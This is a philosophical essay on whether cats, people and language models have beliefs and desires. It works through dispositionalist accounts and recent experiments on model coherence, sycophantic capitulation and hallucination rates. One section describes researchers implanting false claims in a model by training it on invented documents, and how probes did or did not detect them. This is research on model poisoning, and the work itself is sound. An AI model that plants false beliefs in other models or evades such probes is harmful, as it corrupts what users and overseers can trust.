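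Davidson accepted that we often have no better way to explain what a dog does than to mention its beliefs. But he pointed out that someone who didn't understand heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain one than to suppose that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. This comparison works against the view that a useful explanation is enough to show that something has beliefs, but not against Bennett, because the missile responds to one kind of input in one kind of way.

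### What exactly does Fido believe?

Stich (*Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, 1979) thinks that beliefs and desires explain the behaviour of higher animals about as well as they explain ours, but that we can't say what the animals' beliefs are. Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. But Fido has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the collarbone of a blue whale, and he couldn't tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in flavoured soy protein. If a person knew this little about bones, we would hesitate to say that they had any beliefs about them.

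David Armstrong suggested that animal psychologists might eventually discover Fido's own concepts. Stich replies that even if they listed all the shapes, textures and chemicals that make Fido treat something as a bone, we still couldn't say Fido believes that an object with that chemical composition is in front of him, since only someone who knows chemistry could believe that. In Stich's view, we can state what someone believes only if they share many of our other beliefs on the subject, and Fido doesn't share them, however much psychologists learn about him.

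Stich leaves open whether Fido has beliefs, and he ends by paraphrasing his young son, who thought that animals do "a little bit" and don't "a little bit". If a belief had to have a content that we could put into words, a future scientist with a theory radically unlike anything we know would have no beliefs about it, which is absurd. He thinks that our ordinary concept of belief combines two features. A belief interacts with perception, desires and other beliefs in characteristic ways, and it has a content that we can state. In most people the two go together, but Fido's states have only the first, and the concept doesn't determine whether that is enough.

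A dispositionalist has less reason to stop there, because on this view a sentence is only our way of describing a pattern of dispositions. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* draws partly on Stalnaker to answer the demand for an exact sentence. For Stalnaker, the content of a belief is a division of possible situations into those that fit it and those that don't. The situations that fit Fido's belief are those in which digging here would turn up something good to gnaw, whether bone or coated plastic. We can describe this division without supposing that Fido has words for it. The belief can also be false, if someone has since dug up the bone, although Stich worried that beliefs whose content we can't express would be neither true nor false.

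People, too, sometimes only partly understand what they say. Frankish more or less understands a sentence about elm, ash and beech trees in a forest, though he couldn't identify any of the three. Stich is right that "Fido believes there is a bone in the yard" is inexact, but we can still use it to predict where Fido will dig and what would make him stop.

### What words add

Nora hears the scratching too. Like her cat, she listens and looks behind the fridge. But she can also tell her flatmate, who then believes in a mouse that he has neither seen nor heard. If he says the noise is only the pipes, she can point out the droppings on the counter, and one of them may change their mind. She can promise to buy a trap on Saturday. He will then rely on her, and he will have grounds to complain if she forgets. She can also decide in January to clear out the cupboards before the landlord's inspection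 on 14 March.

Murphy reports Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we can say a dog expects his master to beat him, but not that he expects his master to beat him *tomorrow*. Dispositions help to explain why. Someone who expects an inspection on 14 March is prone to act in ways that depend on that date rather than the 13th or the 15th. A cat may learn what time of day its food arrives, but it is hard to think of anything it could do in January to show that it expected something on 14 March. But Nora can write the date on a calendar, tell her flatmate and count the days.

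Cats can recognise some words. In *Cats learn the names of their friend cats in their daily lives*, house cats looked longer at a screen when they heard the name of a cat they lived with and then saw a different cat's face, although cats from cat cafés did not. But a cat can't use a name to tell anyone something, so it never has to stand by what it has said. If Nora tells her flatmate that there are mice and then assures the landlord that there are none, she contradicts herself, and either of them can ask her to explain. She can also notice the contradiction and decide which claim to withdraw. Her cat doesn't contradict itself by watching the fridge on Monday and ignoring it on Tuesday.

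### Beliefs and opinions

Dennett thought that language gives people a further kind of attitude, which he called *opinion*. People who have a language encounter many sentences and have to sort them into true and false. In Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, a character reads aloud from a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berditchev. Dennett remembered the sentence and said he would bet on it in a quiz show, though without much conviction. He contrasted this with the beliefs he got by looking around him, which as far as he could tell involved no sentences. An opinion is an attitude to a sentence, so someone can hold one without knowing who Balzac was or where Berditchev is.

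Frankish argues that people also put such commitments to more serious use. He calls the kind of belief we share with other animals *basic belief*. It consists in dispositions like those of the cat at the fridge and needs no words. A *superbelief* is a commitment to use a claim as a premise in conscious reasoning, which is usually in words. Suppose a man has accepted that he should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a certain brand of crackers contains it. He concludes that he should avoid the crackers and leaves them on the shelf. Similarly, a *superdesire* is a commitment to treat some outcome as a goal. When we tell a child to decide what she wants, we are urging her to form one.

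On Frankish's account, a superbelief depends on a basic belief. The man's superbelief that the crackers contain monosodium glutamate consists in his basic belief that he has committed himself to treating this as a premise. If he were not disposed to remember and respect that commitment, it would have no effect on what he ate.

Schwitzgebel would place the visitors to the glass walkway between believing and not believing that the glass will hold them. Frankish's view suggests another description, in which they have accepted the premise that it will, but have the basic dispositions of people who think it may not. The two descriptions predict much the same behaviour, but Frankish's also explains how the conflict can arise. It doesn't predict whether the premise or the basic dispositions will determine what a visitor does on reaching the edge.

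### Dennett's tower

Dennett placed creatures on the floors of an imaginary tower according to how they solve problems. On the ground floor are *Darwinian creatures*, whose responses natural selection has fixed. *Skinnerian creatures*, on the next floor, can also learn by trial and error, as a cat does if it keeps returning to the gap where it once caught a mouse. *Popperian creatures* use information about the world to work out the likely results of several actions and try only the promising ones. *Gregorian creatures* have language and other tools from their culture, so Nora can find out which bait works by reading a leaflet, without testing any bait herself.

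A cat is at least Skinnerian. If it goes round to the far side of the fridge because the mouse is likely to come out there, it is Popperian as well, but it might have learned to do this by trial and error. To tell the difference, we would have to watch it in a kitchen whose layout it knew but where it had never hunted. The experiments with rattling containers and displaced voices give some evidence that cats form expectations about things they can't see. A Popperian creature needs such expectations, but it also compares possible actions, and the experiments don't show cats doing that.

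Frankish adds a top level for creatures that use language to make explicit commitments and reason from them. He argues that this level depends on the levels below it. A person reasoning in words still has to decide which premises to accept, which goals to pursue and whether to act on the conclusion, and Frankish thinks these decisions ultimately rely on quick, unspoken abilities like those of other animals.

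If cognitive abilities form a tower, every creature with the higher abilities also has the lower ones. Godfrey-Smith (2017), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, treats this as an open question for each pair of abilities. One may always evolve before the other, or the two may evolve separately on different branches of the evolutionary tree. In humans the order is clear enough, since babies want, expect and search for things before they can talk. But even if the lower abilities always evolved first, engineers might not have to build them first.

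When Nora says there is a mouse behind the fridge, her flatmate can expect her to look there, jump if something brushes her foot, and come home on Saturday with a trap, because her words and actions belong to the same pattern of dispositions. Her cat has many of these dispositions but no words, so it is fairly easy to place between a thermostat and Nora as a believer and agent, although it hears much higher sounds than she does. A language model is harder to place because it has the words without most of the rest, which Frankish calls "a penthouse without the lower floors". It can produce a report of the mouse, an argument about the droppings and a promise to buy a trap. Nora's flatmate can check her report by watching what she does next, but he can only ask a model another question if its only output is text.

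## Are dispositions to speak enough for belief?

Schwitzgebel points out that whether a model that only produces text can have beliefs depends on which behaviour matters for belief. If belief requires dispositions to bodily action in the world we share, a robot might have beliefs but a text-only model never could. If dispositions to use language are enough, the model could have beliefs too.

Marcus's account puts more weight on bodily action, since she treated assent to a sentence as only part of the evidence about what someone believes. Stalnaker's definition doesn't mention bodies, so printing a sentence could count as acting on a belief, but only if it tended to satisfy a desire. A model without desires would therefore have no beliefs. For Dennett, any behaviour counts if attributing beliefs helps us predict it. A representationalist would look for an internal state that stands for the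 fact and guides what the model does. On Schwitzgebel's wide account, a model with all the right dispositions to speak but no conscious experience would be at best an in-between case.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) compares the interpretationist answer with the view of the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who classes language models with libraries and printing presses. A library has no beliefs, though its books are full of meaningful sentences, and a model's new sentences might get their meaning from the human sentences in its training data. This explanation works less well for new names. Suppose a user describes a stray dog, the model suggests calling it Biscuit, and it later writes "Biscuit should see a vet." No earlier text used the name for this dog. The simplest explanation is that the model meant to refer to the dog, and if interpretationism is true,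 that is evidence that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. But a model could keep using a name correctly only because the name is already in the conversation, and the strength of the evidence depends largely on how much of the model's use of the name this can explain.

### Two to the right of manganese

Schwitzgebel doesn't think we need to know whether models are conscious before we can usefully describe what they "think". His term belief* covers the behavioural dispositions of a believer and the cognitive ones that we can explain through behaviour. (David Chalmers's "quasi-belief" has a similar purpose.) Schwitzgebel lists five conditions for a language model to have a belief*, and one of his examples is the fact that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. A model believes* this if:

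- It consistently answers "cobalt", or something equivalent, when someone asks which element is two to the right of manganese.
- It often relies on the fact when it is relevant to something else, for example when listing the elements between chromium and nickel.
- It rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it, or denies what plainly follows from it, such as that exactly one element lies between the two.
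- It commonly draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing. If it believes* that manganese has atomic number 25 and that the numbers rise by one at each step, it gives cobalt the number 27.
- These tendencies are fairly stable unless someone presents evidence against the fact. A user who merely insists on iron has presented none.

He left the conditions imprecise on purpose, because our concepts of personality traits and human beliefs are imprecise too. None of the conditions requires the belief* to be true.

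On 11 March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model, which element is two to the right of manganese. It first answered iron, then worked out that the atomic number must be 27, "which is iron", then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. At other times it answered correctly. ChatGPT 4.5 was also inconsistent about whether waffles are better than eggs. Schwitzgebel concluded that models didn't yet generally meet his conditions, though they did much better on common knowledge such as the capital of France.

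Newer models have since replaced both of these. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, dropped a scientific reasoning test called GPQA Diamond from its main index because it had become too easy for the best models. That is good evidence that these models answer hard science questions correctly, but most of Schwitzgebel's conditions concern how a model's answers to different questions fit together.

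### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this fit directly. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In one, the model read about a patient and considered whether they had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In the third, it predicted the results of social science experiments. For each case, the model answered 16 separate prompts: one for a probability, two for ratings, and 13 for decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

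Twelve of the decisions came with explicit rules or stakes. Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has the disease is 25%. It should order the test if the instructions are to test everyone whose risk is above 20%, or if missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test. It should also accept a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, because the expected gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points. But it should decline the test if the threshold is 33% or a missed case is only twice as bad, and decline the bet if it gains only two points. Chisholm's point about desires is less of a problem here because the prompts specify what to aim for, though the model still has to follow them.

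Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. They estimated it from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The predictions stayed accurate for subjects and kinds of stakes the researchers had left out when fitting their formula. With the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers together.

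Weaker models were much less coherent. They often required a higher probability before acting when a prompt described the choice as a bet. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model examined for it. So some models have something that works much like a degree of belief, at least across these questions. But every "decision" in the experiment was only text, and no patient was tested as a result. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

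Models are less reliable when they explain their own choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, set out to test Schwitzgebel's approach. They had four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how readily patients keep taking them. The model also named the attribute that had mattered most. A simple formula that weighted the four attributes was fitted to the model's choices on 400 problems, and it predicted 80.4 per cent of its choices on 100 new ones. But the attribute the model named matched the one that contributed most in the formula only 61 per cent of the time. That is better than guessing, though not hugely. Each option was worse on at least one attribute, so when the formula predicted the choice correctly, a random pick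 from the attributes that favoured the chosen option would have matched at least a third of the time.

A model can therefore consistently prioritize safety without reliably reporting that it does. None of Schwitzgebel's five conditions requires this kind of self-knowledge, so a model that lacks it can still believe* that one drug is safer than another. But we shouldn't treat the model's account of why it chose a drug as conclusive.

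### Cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers can also test how deep a belief goes by creating one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. The claims ranged from the plausible, such as that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to the absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than its square.

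The researchers compared three methods. The first was to state the claim in the instructions that precede a conversation. The second was to edit the model's weights directly so that, for instance, it gave the ideal temperature for baking cakes as 450°F instead of 350°F. The third was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents that supported the claim, such as articles and textbook passages, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

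The researchers then gave the model tasks to which the claim was relevant. After implanting the claim about cakes, they asked it for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the instructions and the invented documents led the model to rely on the false claims in tasks like these, though less often when a claim was absurd. Direct editing usually failed to produce this effect.

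Next they challenged the model. They told it that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense, or asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The model that had only read the claim in its instructions often abandoned it. The model trained on documents usually kept it, except for some of the most absurd claims, and often tried to persuade its opponent. In another test, on six claims, having a reasoning model think longer before answering made almost no difference.

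Schwitzgebel's conditions imply that the model trained on documents has the false belief* that cakes bake at 450°F. The model given instructions is more like one that has just read that Orrin is the capital of Veldania. The two models may answer a direct question the same way, and even write the same code for the oven, but only the trained model has a stable disposition to do so.

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as a mistake when asked to criticise a text that stated it. As with Geraldine and her son, we can describe what the model does in each situation without deciding which response shows what it really believes*.

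Another language model classified most of the answers in these tests, and the researchers left out those it labeled ambiguous. A model that often hedged could therefore look more decided than it was.

### Arguing against arithmetic

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to make models abandon claims that almost everyone accepts: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat, that evolution is real, that astronauts landed on the Moon, and that Barcelona isn't the capital of Spain. They tested eight models in autumn 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, with five conversations for each model and claim. They appealed to the model's trust, raised general doubts about whether a model can know anything, and used its earlier concessions against it, but they offered no evidence against the claims.

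Every model endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement at least once. The 2025 models typically did so within three to eight turns. Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted pressure that had worked on the older ones and gave way only after further argument.

This looks like a failure of stability, and Schwitzgebel himself cites work by the same three researchers as a caution about how firmly models hold common knowledge. But we can't tell from the study how common such failures are, because a model counted as having given way if it did so in just one of five conversations. A model that gave way in one conversation out of ten would still have a 41 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five (1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41).

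Sokol and colleagues didn't run the same conversations with people. A student who loses an argument with a sceptic may admit that she can't be certain the Earth is round, and then book a flight that makes sense only if it is. Her booking shows that she never stopped believing it. We can't check a text-only model's beliefs this way. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described how sunsets and horizons would work on a flat Earth. This may mean that the change had spread to its other dispositions, but a model that was playing along could have written the same thing. The researchers told the models not to treat the claim as a hypothesis and didn't count answers that openly did so, but they accept that some of the answers they counted may still have been pretence.

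### Saying "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know the answer to a question can usually say so. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this disposition in language models with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the proportion of wrong answers, as opposed to admissions of not knowing, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly.

Leading models guessed at very different rates in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, gives 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon,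 guessed 4 per cent of the time.

Suppose that two models each answer 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, the first answers 236 wrongly (59 per cent) and the second 16 (4 per cent), and they decline to answer the rest. When the first model answers, it is right 72 per cent of the time (600 out of 836), and the second is right 97 per cent of the time (600 out of 616). The same confident sentence is therefore much better evidence of knowledge when it comes from the second model.

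A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 per cent.

A high rate also doesn't show that a model has no beliefs*. Quiz contestants guess when they don't know an answer, but they still have beliefs about other things. Some of the wrong answers may also express stable false beliefs*, like the one about cakes, rather than guesses. To find out, we could ask each question ten times in different words. A model that is guessing will probably give several different answers, whereas a model with a false belief* will keep giving the same one. Artificial Analysis has a separate test, AA-Symmetry, that similarly checks whether a decision stays the same when someone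 rewords or reorders the options or negates the question. The high rates do show that some of the most capable models often sound as if they believe something when they have no settled view on it. Schwitzgebel's practical problem of finding where a model's beliefs* end is therefore still unsolved.

### Is the pot full?

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that the word "belief" properly applies to creatures that can check their beliefs against the world. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he denied that a simple question-answering system built on a language model has beliefs, strictly speaking. Its basic function is to continue sequences of words in statistically likely ways, and it can't compare its output with anything outside the text.

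He clarified this in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He accepts that it is natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks" she wrote a certain paper, and much easier than describing what the model's weights dispose it to print. But there is no point in asking a simple chatbot whether the pot is full of water, because it can't look, as Nora could.

The objection is convincing for beliefs about pots, because a text-only model has no information about Nora's kitchen except what she types and can't go and look. It is less convincing for beliefs about cobalt. Hardly anyone has established the order of the elements by experiment. People read it in a table, and if challenged they would check another table. A model can also respond to evidence that reaches it as text. If Nora writes that the pot has boiled dry, it should stop telling her to add the pasta.

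A defender of Shanahan can reply that a chemistry student who has only read about cobalt would still look into the pot if she were in the kitchen, whereas a text-only model has no such disposition. Strawson's weather watchers lack such dispositions too, but they have experiences as well as inferences, and the model may have only inferences. Shanahan allows that systems come closer to having beliefs when they can take in images, retrieve web pages or run code, as many products now can.

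### Thin ice and St Helena

A belief that shows itself only in speech might also be called an opinion in Dennett's sense, like his readiness to bet that Balzac married in Berditchev. But even if Llama's false claim about cakes is an opinion, it is much better connected to other topics than Dennett's. Dennett could have said very little else about the wedding, while Llama's claim affected how it programmed an oven and its answer about how much a bakery should spend on repairs.

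How many of the relevant dispositions a text-only model lacks depends on what the belief is about. A model might warn people about thin ice and draw conclusions from it, as Ryle's skater does, but it has no counterpart to his wary skating or his shudders. It could match nearly all of the profile for believing that Napoleon died on St Helena, apart from the feelings. So we needn't choose either bodily action or language as the test for every belief. It seems too strict to deny that a model believes* something about Napoleon because it lacks the bodily dispositions that go with believing the ice is thin.

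In the spirit of Davidson's argument about the dog and the oak, someone might doubt that a model can believe anything about an island if it has never seen the sea and couldn't sail anywhere. But people often have beliefs about things with less direct contact than this doubt seems to require, as Frankish does about elms and beeches. Frankish has seen plenty of trees, though, so his example doesn't settle the harder question of whether a system could have all of its concepts secondhand.

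### Looking inside

A representationalist will want evidence about what happens inside the model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it belief-like. *Accuracy* requires that the state mostly track the truth on subjects the model has learned about. *Coherence* requires that it be consistent, for example by not marking both a claim and its negation as true. *Uniformity* requires the same kind of state across subjects such as chemistry and geography. *Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its answers. This last condition matters because researchers might be able to read the truth of a sentence from a model's internal numbers even if those numbers had no effect on what it wrote.

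The usual tool for such readings is a *probe*, a statistical classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers they produce inside the model. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on general knowledge and then applied them to the implanted claims. The probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false, whether the model had got the false claim from its instructions or from invented documents, except when the claim was absurd. But the model that got the claims from its instructions often dropped them when challenged, which anyone relying on the probes alone would not have expected.

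The researchers also trained stricter probes to find implanted falsehoods in a smaller model. The probes detected most of them, but when the model had learned the claims from documents, the probes missed every claim about events after its original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. A successful detection doesn't show that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe may have picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the invented documents than in ordinary web pages.

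*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that even research on a model's internal states depends on evidence about its behaviour. Suppose we found a state that was active whenever the periodic table came up. We would have to see what it led the model to write before we could call it the belief that cobalt is two places from manganese.

Two of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, coherence and use, are close to what Schwitzgebel requires of a model's words. They disagree with him about a model that satisfies his conditions without having any state that satisfies theirs. Schwitzgebel would treat it like Jordan and say that it has the belief*. He can still welcome internal evidence, because nobody can test a model in every possible conversation. If a single state produced all of the model's answers about cobalt, we could expect it to answer consistently in conversations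 we haven't tried. A model that relied on a hundred separately memorised phrases might well revert to iron when the wording changed.

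## Does a chatbot want anything when it speaks?

Someone who believes the building they are in is on fire will run out only if they want to stay alive or want something else they would lose by staying. Likewise, a model that wanted and intended nothing could have thousands of beliefs* about cobalt, cakes and Napoleon without being an agent. The simplest case is a chatbot that only converses. Models that operate tools can do more and raise further questions.

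### One sentence, three acts

Nora's flatmate is cleaning the shower and is about to add vinegar to the bleach. Nora says, "That makes chlorine gas." The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts in cases like this. Nora performs a *locutionary* act by uttering a meaningful sentence. In uttering it she warns her flatmate, which is an *illocutionary* act. Asserting, promising, advising and asking are also illocutionary acts, which philosophers often call speech acts. By warning him she alarms him and gets him to put the vinegar down, which is a *perlocutionary* act. She has warned him as long as he hears and understands her, but whether she also stops him depends on what he does next.

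If he had asked a chatbot whether he could add vinegar to bleach, it might have produced the same sentence with the same effect. Would the chatbot have warned him, or only produced a sentence that people use for warning? People who warn someone usually want that person to avoid some harm, so the answer seems to depend on what, if anything, the chatbot wants.

### Balzac's wedding and the chat game

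Frankish argues that a chatbot's only desire is to give suitable replies in conversation, not to keep anybody safe. He adopts Dennett's generous standard, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires help us predict its behaviour. Borrowing Dennett's example, he asked an early version of ChatGPT where Balzac was married. It named Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and added that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, that the bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a reader called Sally should go there to see where her favourite author was married. In another trial it put the wedding in Paris. If we knew only that its developers had trained it to converse, we could predict that its answers would be suitable, but not what they would be. To predict what it will tell Sally, we have to suppose it believes that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

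Frankish then asks whether the model wants to warn anyone. Dennett ascribes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. A thirsty animal needs water, so we suppose it wants water. People need one another's cooperation, so we suppose they want to inform, warn and persuade each other. But a language model doesn't feed itself or reproduce, and its weights stay the same however well a conversation goes. Frankish can't find any need of the model's that a warning would serve, so he sees no reason to ascribe a desire to warn.

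Frankish now has a system with many beliefs but no motive for saying anything, and he finds one by comparing it to a chess computer. We predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it has beliefs about the position. It doesn't play for fun or to pass the time, so the simplest motive to ascribe to it is a desire to play chess. He proposes that a chatbot similarly wants to play the *chat game*, in which a single player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that would count as cooperative in a human conversation. He takes the standards from the philosopher Paul Grice, for whom a cooperative speaker is informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction or verse.

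In Frankish's view, the chatbot answered "Berdychiv" because it wanted to play the game and believed that this was a good move. It believed this because it believed that Balzac was married there and that Frankish's question made the fact relevant. It did not inform Frankish of anything, because he thinks chatbots never assert, warn, advise or apologise. Their only illocutionary act is making a move in the game. He calls them "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". *Conative* states are stances toward action, such as desires and intentions, so he means that chatbots have many beliefs but only one goal.

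Frankish admits that we might say the same of Nora if we had only her words to go on. But she would also snatch the bottle and open a window, and a fondness for conversation wouldn't predict either action.

### Must desires come from needs?

The argument relies heavily on the premise about needs, and Frankish's own comparison weakens it. He says that a chess computer has no needs, yet he ascribes a desire to play chess to it because doing so predicts its moves. If predicting behavior is enough to justify ascribing a desire, a lack of needs can't rule out a desire to warn. It only gives us less reason to expect one. People also want things they don't need, such as stamps for a collection.

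Dispositionalists have a further reason to reject the premise. They hold that what a system wants depends on what it is prone to do, and perhaps to think and feel. If Nora could live without food, shelter or company, she would still want her flatmate to stop, as long as she was still prone to shout at him and grab the bottle.

If a chatbot's aims don't come from needs, they might come from its training. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend this idea by comparing a chatbot with a heart and an orange juicer. A heart's purpose is to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive, and a juicer's purpose is to extract juice because someone designed it to. A language model has no ancestors, and nobody chose its billions of weights, but training, like natural selection, preserves what succeeds. The better the weights score, the less they change in the next round.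 Cappelen and Dever think it would be arbitrary to accept that evolution can create aims but deny that training can.

That seems right about purposes, but a heart doesn't *want* to pump blood. A model's training also suggests more than one purpose. Pretraining rewarded predicting the next token, and later training rewarded replies that people rated highly. Frankish considers treating a chatbot as a player of a next-word game. He objects that we could predict its answers about Balzac only by attributing to it extremely detailed beliefs about sequences of words, which would be no easier than predicting them from its design. He regards the later training as practice at the chat game.

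But practice of this kind could also produce more specific aims. A base model may continue the question about vinegar and bleach with more questions about cleaning, or with a forum post recommending the mixture. If raters consistently prefer replies that mention the gas, an assistant trained on their preferences will be prone to mention it, even to users who didn't ask about safety. Whether this amounts to a desire to warn people depends on what other dispositions the assistant has.

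### One desire or several?

Frankish claims that once we ascribe to a chatbot the desire to play the chat game, ascribing further desires doesn't help us predict what it will say. Suppose a user writes, "Is vinegar an acid? One word only. I'm about to pour it into some bleach." If cooperation means following the user's instructions, the best move is "Yes". A chatbot that wanted to protect the user would exceed the one-word limit to give a warning, and many current assistants probably would too. Frankish can reply that the chat game already calls for a warning, since decent human speakers would also give one, but then the rules of the game include protecting people.

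Frankish also needs extra rules to explain refusals. In one of the trials by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 declined to translate instructions for making an explosive, although a translation would have been informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Persuasion is easier for Frankish to explain. When the model with the false belief* about baking cakes tried to persuade its opponent, it was arguing for what it believed*, as a truthful player should.

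Cappelen and Dever describe a harder case. We can show ChatGPT a chess position and ask it to choose whether to play to win or to lose, and it can pick either goal and move accordingly. Both goals are compatible with a desire to play chess or to chat, so we have to know which one it picked to predict its next move. Frankish allows desires that serve the main one, such as a desire to produce a particular sentence, and he could count a desire to lose at chess among them. But someone who ultimately wants only to be happy may want hundreds of other things as means to happiness, and we wouldn't call them conatively bankrupt.

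There may be no fact about whether a chatbot has one desire or several. Suppose its replies fit a scheme that gives 3 points for answering the question, 2 for keeping to the requested length and 6 for preventing an injury. "Yes" scores 5, and "Yes, but don't mix them, because that makes chlorine gas" scores 9, since it prevents an injury but exceeds the requested length. We could say the chatbot has three desires of different strengths, or one desire to do well in a game with these rules. Both descriptions predict the same reply to every message. Frankish himself thinks that a belief about Balzac and a belief about which sentences make good moves are probably "notational variants", two ways of describing one pattern. If so, "it wants to play a game whose rules protect people" and "it wants to protect people" should also be variants, at least while the only behaviour we have to predict is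 text.

### Acting in text

Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that producing text is too limited an activity to express desires. They reply that text offers a large enough space of actions. People can resign, buy a house or end a friendship in writing. They add that we could still credit an imagined human who does everything through text with beliefs and desires. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't show that everything that writes has desires, because we naturally imagine such a person getting bored between messages or hoping for a reply.

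Goldstein and Levinstein also cite bargaining experiments that Mei and colleagues published in 2024, using two versions of ChatGPT that newer models have long surpassed. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split some money, and if the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything. After a turn as responder, the older version offered more as proposer, while the newer version's offer didn't change. After a turn as proposer, the newer version asked for less as responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of behaviour suggests that the models could use game theory to deal with other agents.

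We can't tell from the results what the models wanted, however. Suppose that responders always accept 50 out of 100 and accept 20 half the time. A selfish proposer keeps 50 by offering 50, but only 40 on average (0.5 × 80) by offering 20. So a selfish proposer and a fair-minded one will both offer half. Economists distinguish them by taking away the responder's right to refuse, since a selfish player will then offer nothing. A model told to earn as much as possible might offer 50 when the responder can refuse and nothing when the responder can't. We could predict both offers by supposing that the model wanted money, but not if we knew only that it wanted to chat. The goal would come from its instructions, but people also take on goals at someone else's request.

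Goldstein and Levinstein conclude only that the matter is open. They think the most serious threat to their case is how much a model's behaviour varies with its prompt. One of their replies is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the variation. Frankish's chat game is a competing explanation. Suppose a user proudly tells a chatbot that Balzac was married in Paris, which is false. A chatbot that wants above all to please should agree, while a good player of the chat game should correct the mistake.

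### Marion Starlight

On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. So a model that names a stray dog Biscuit, and keeps using the name for that dog, seems to have intended the name to refer to it. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald develop this argument with two more cases. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and list some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description fits Robespierre, whom presumably nobody had called by that name before. In the other case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then uses the names to describe it,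 so the parts are new as well as the names.

Perhaps the intention belongs to some human being instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- *The people who rated the model's replies in training.* But they expect that models without this training could do the task almost as well.
- *The developers.* The maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones that nobody has thought of. But one team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the names had meaning in one case and not in the other.
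- *The user.* But a program that strings words together at random could produce the same request by chance.
- *The reader.* Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising. But if a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the next day's weather from it, and it still wouldn't be a word.

Each of these replies relies on a judgement about whether the names would have meaning in some unusual situation, and readers may not share it. Lederman and Mahowald themselves have some sympathy for the view that the invented names don't refer to anything. The argument also supports only a modest intention, to keep using a word for a certain man. Frankish could accept that, since using "Marion Starlight" consistently is a good move in the chat game. A dispositionalist can accept it too, and test it by asking the model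 whether Marion Starlight was ever emperor of France. A model that intends the name for Robespierre should say no.

### From answering to wanting

Cappelen and Dever think philosophers have made this question harder than it is. They start by observing that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. If it reliably answers questions about a subject, it knows things about that subject, and therefore believes them. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent.

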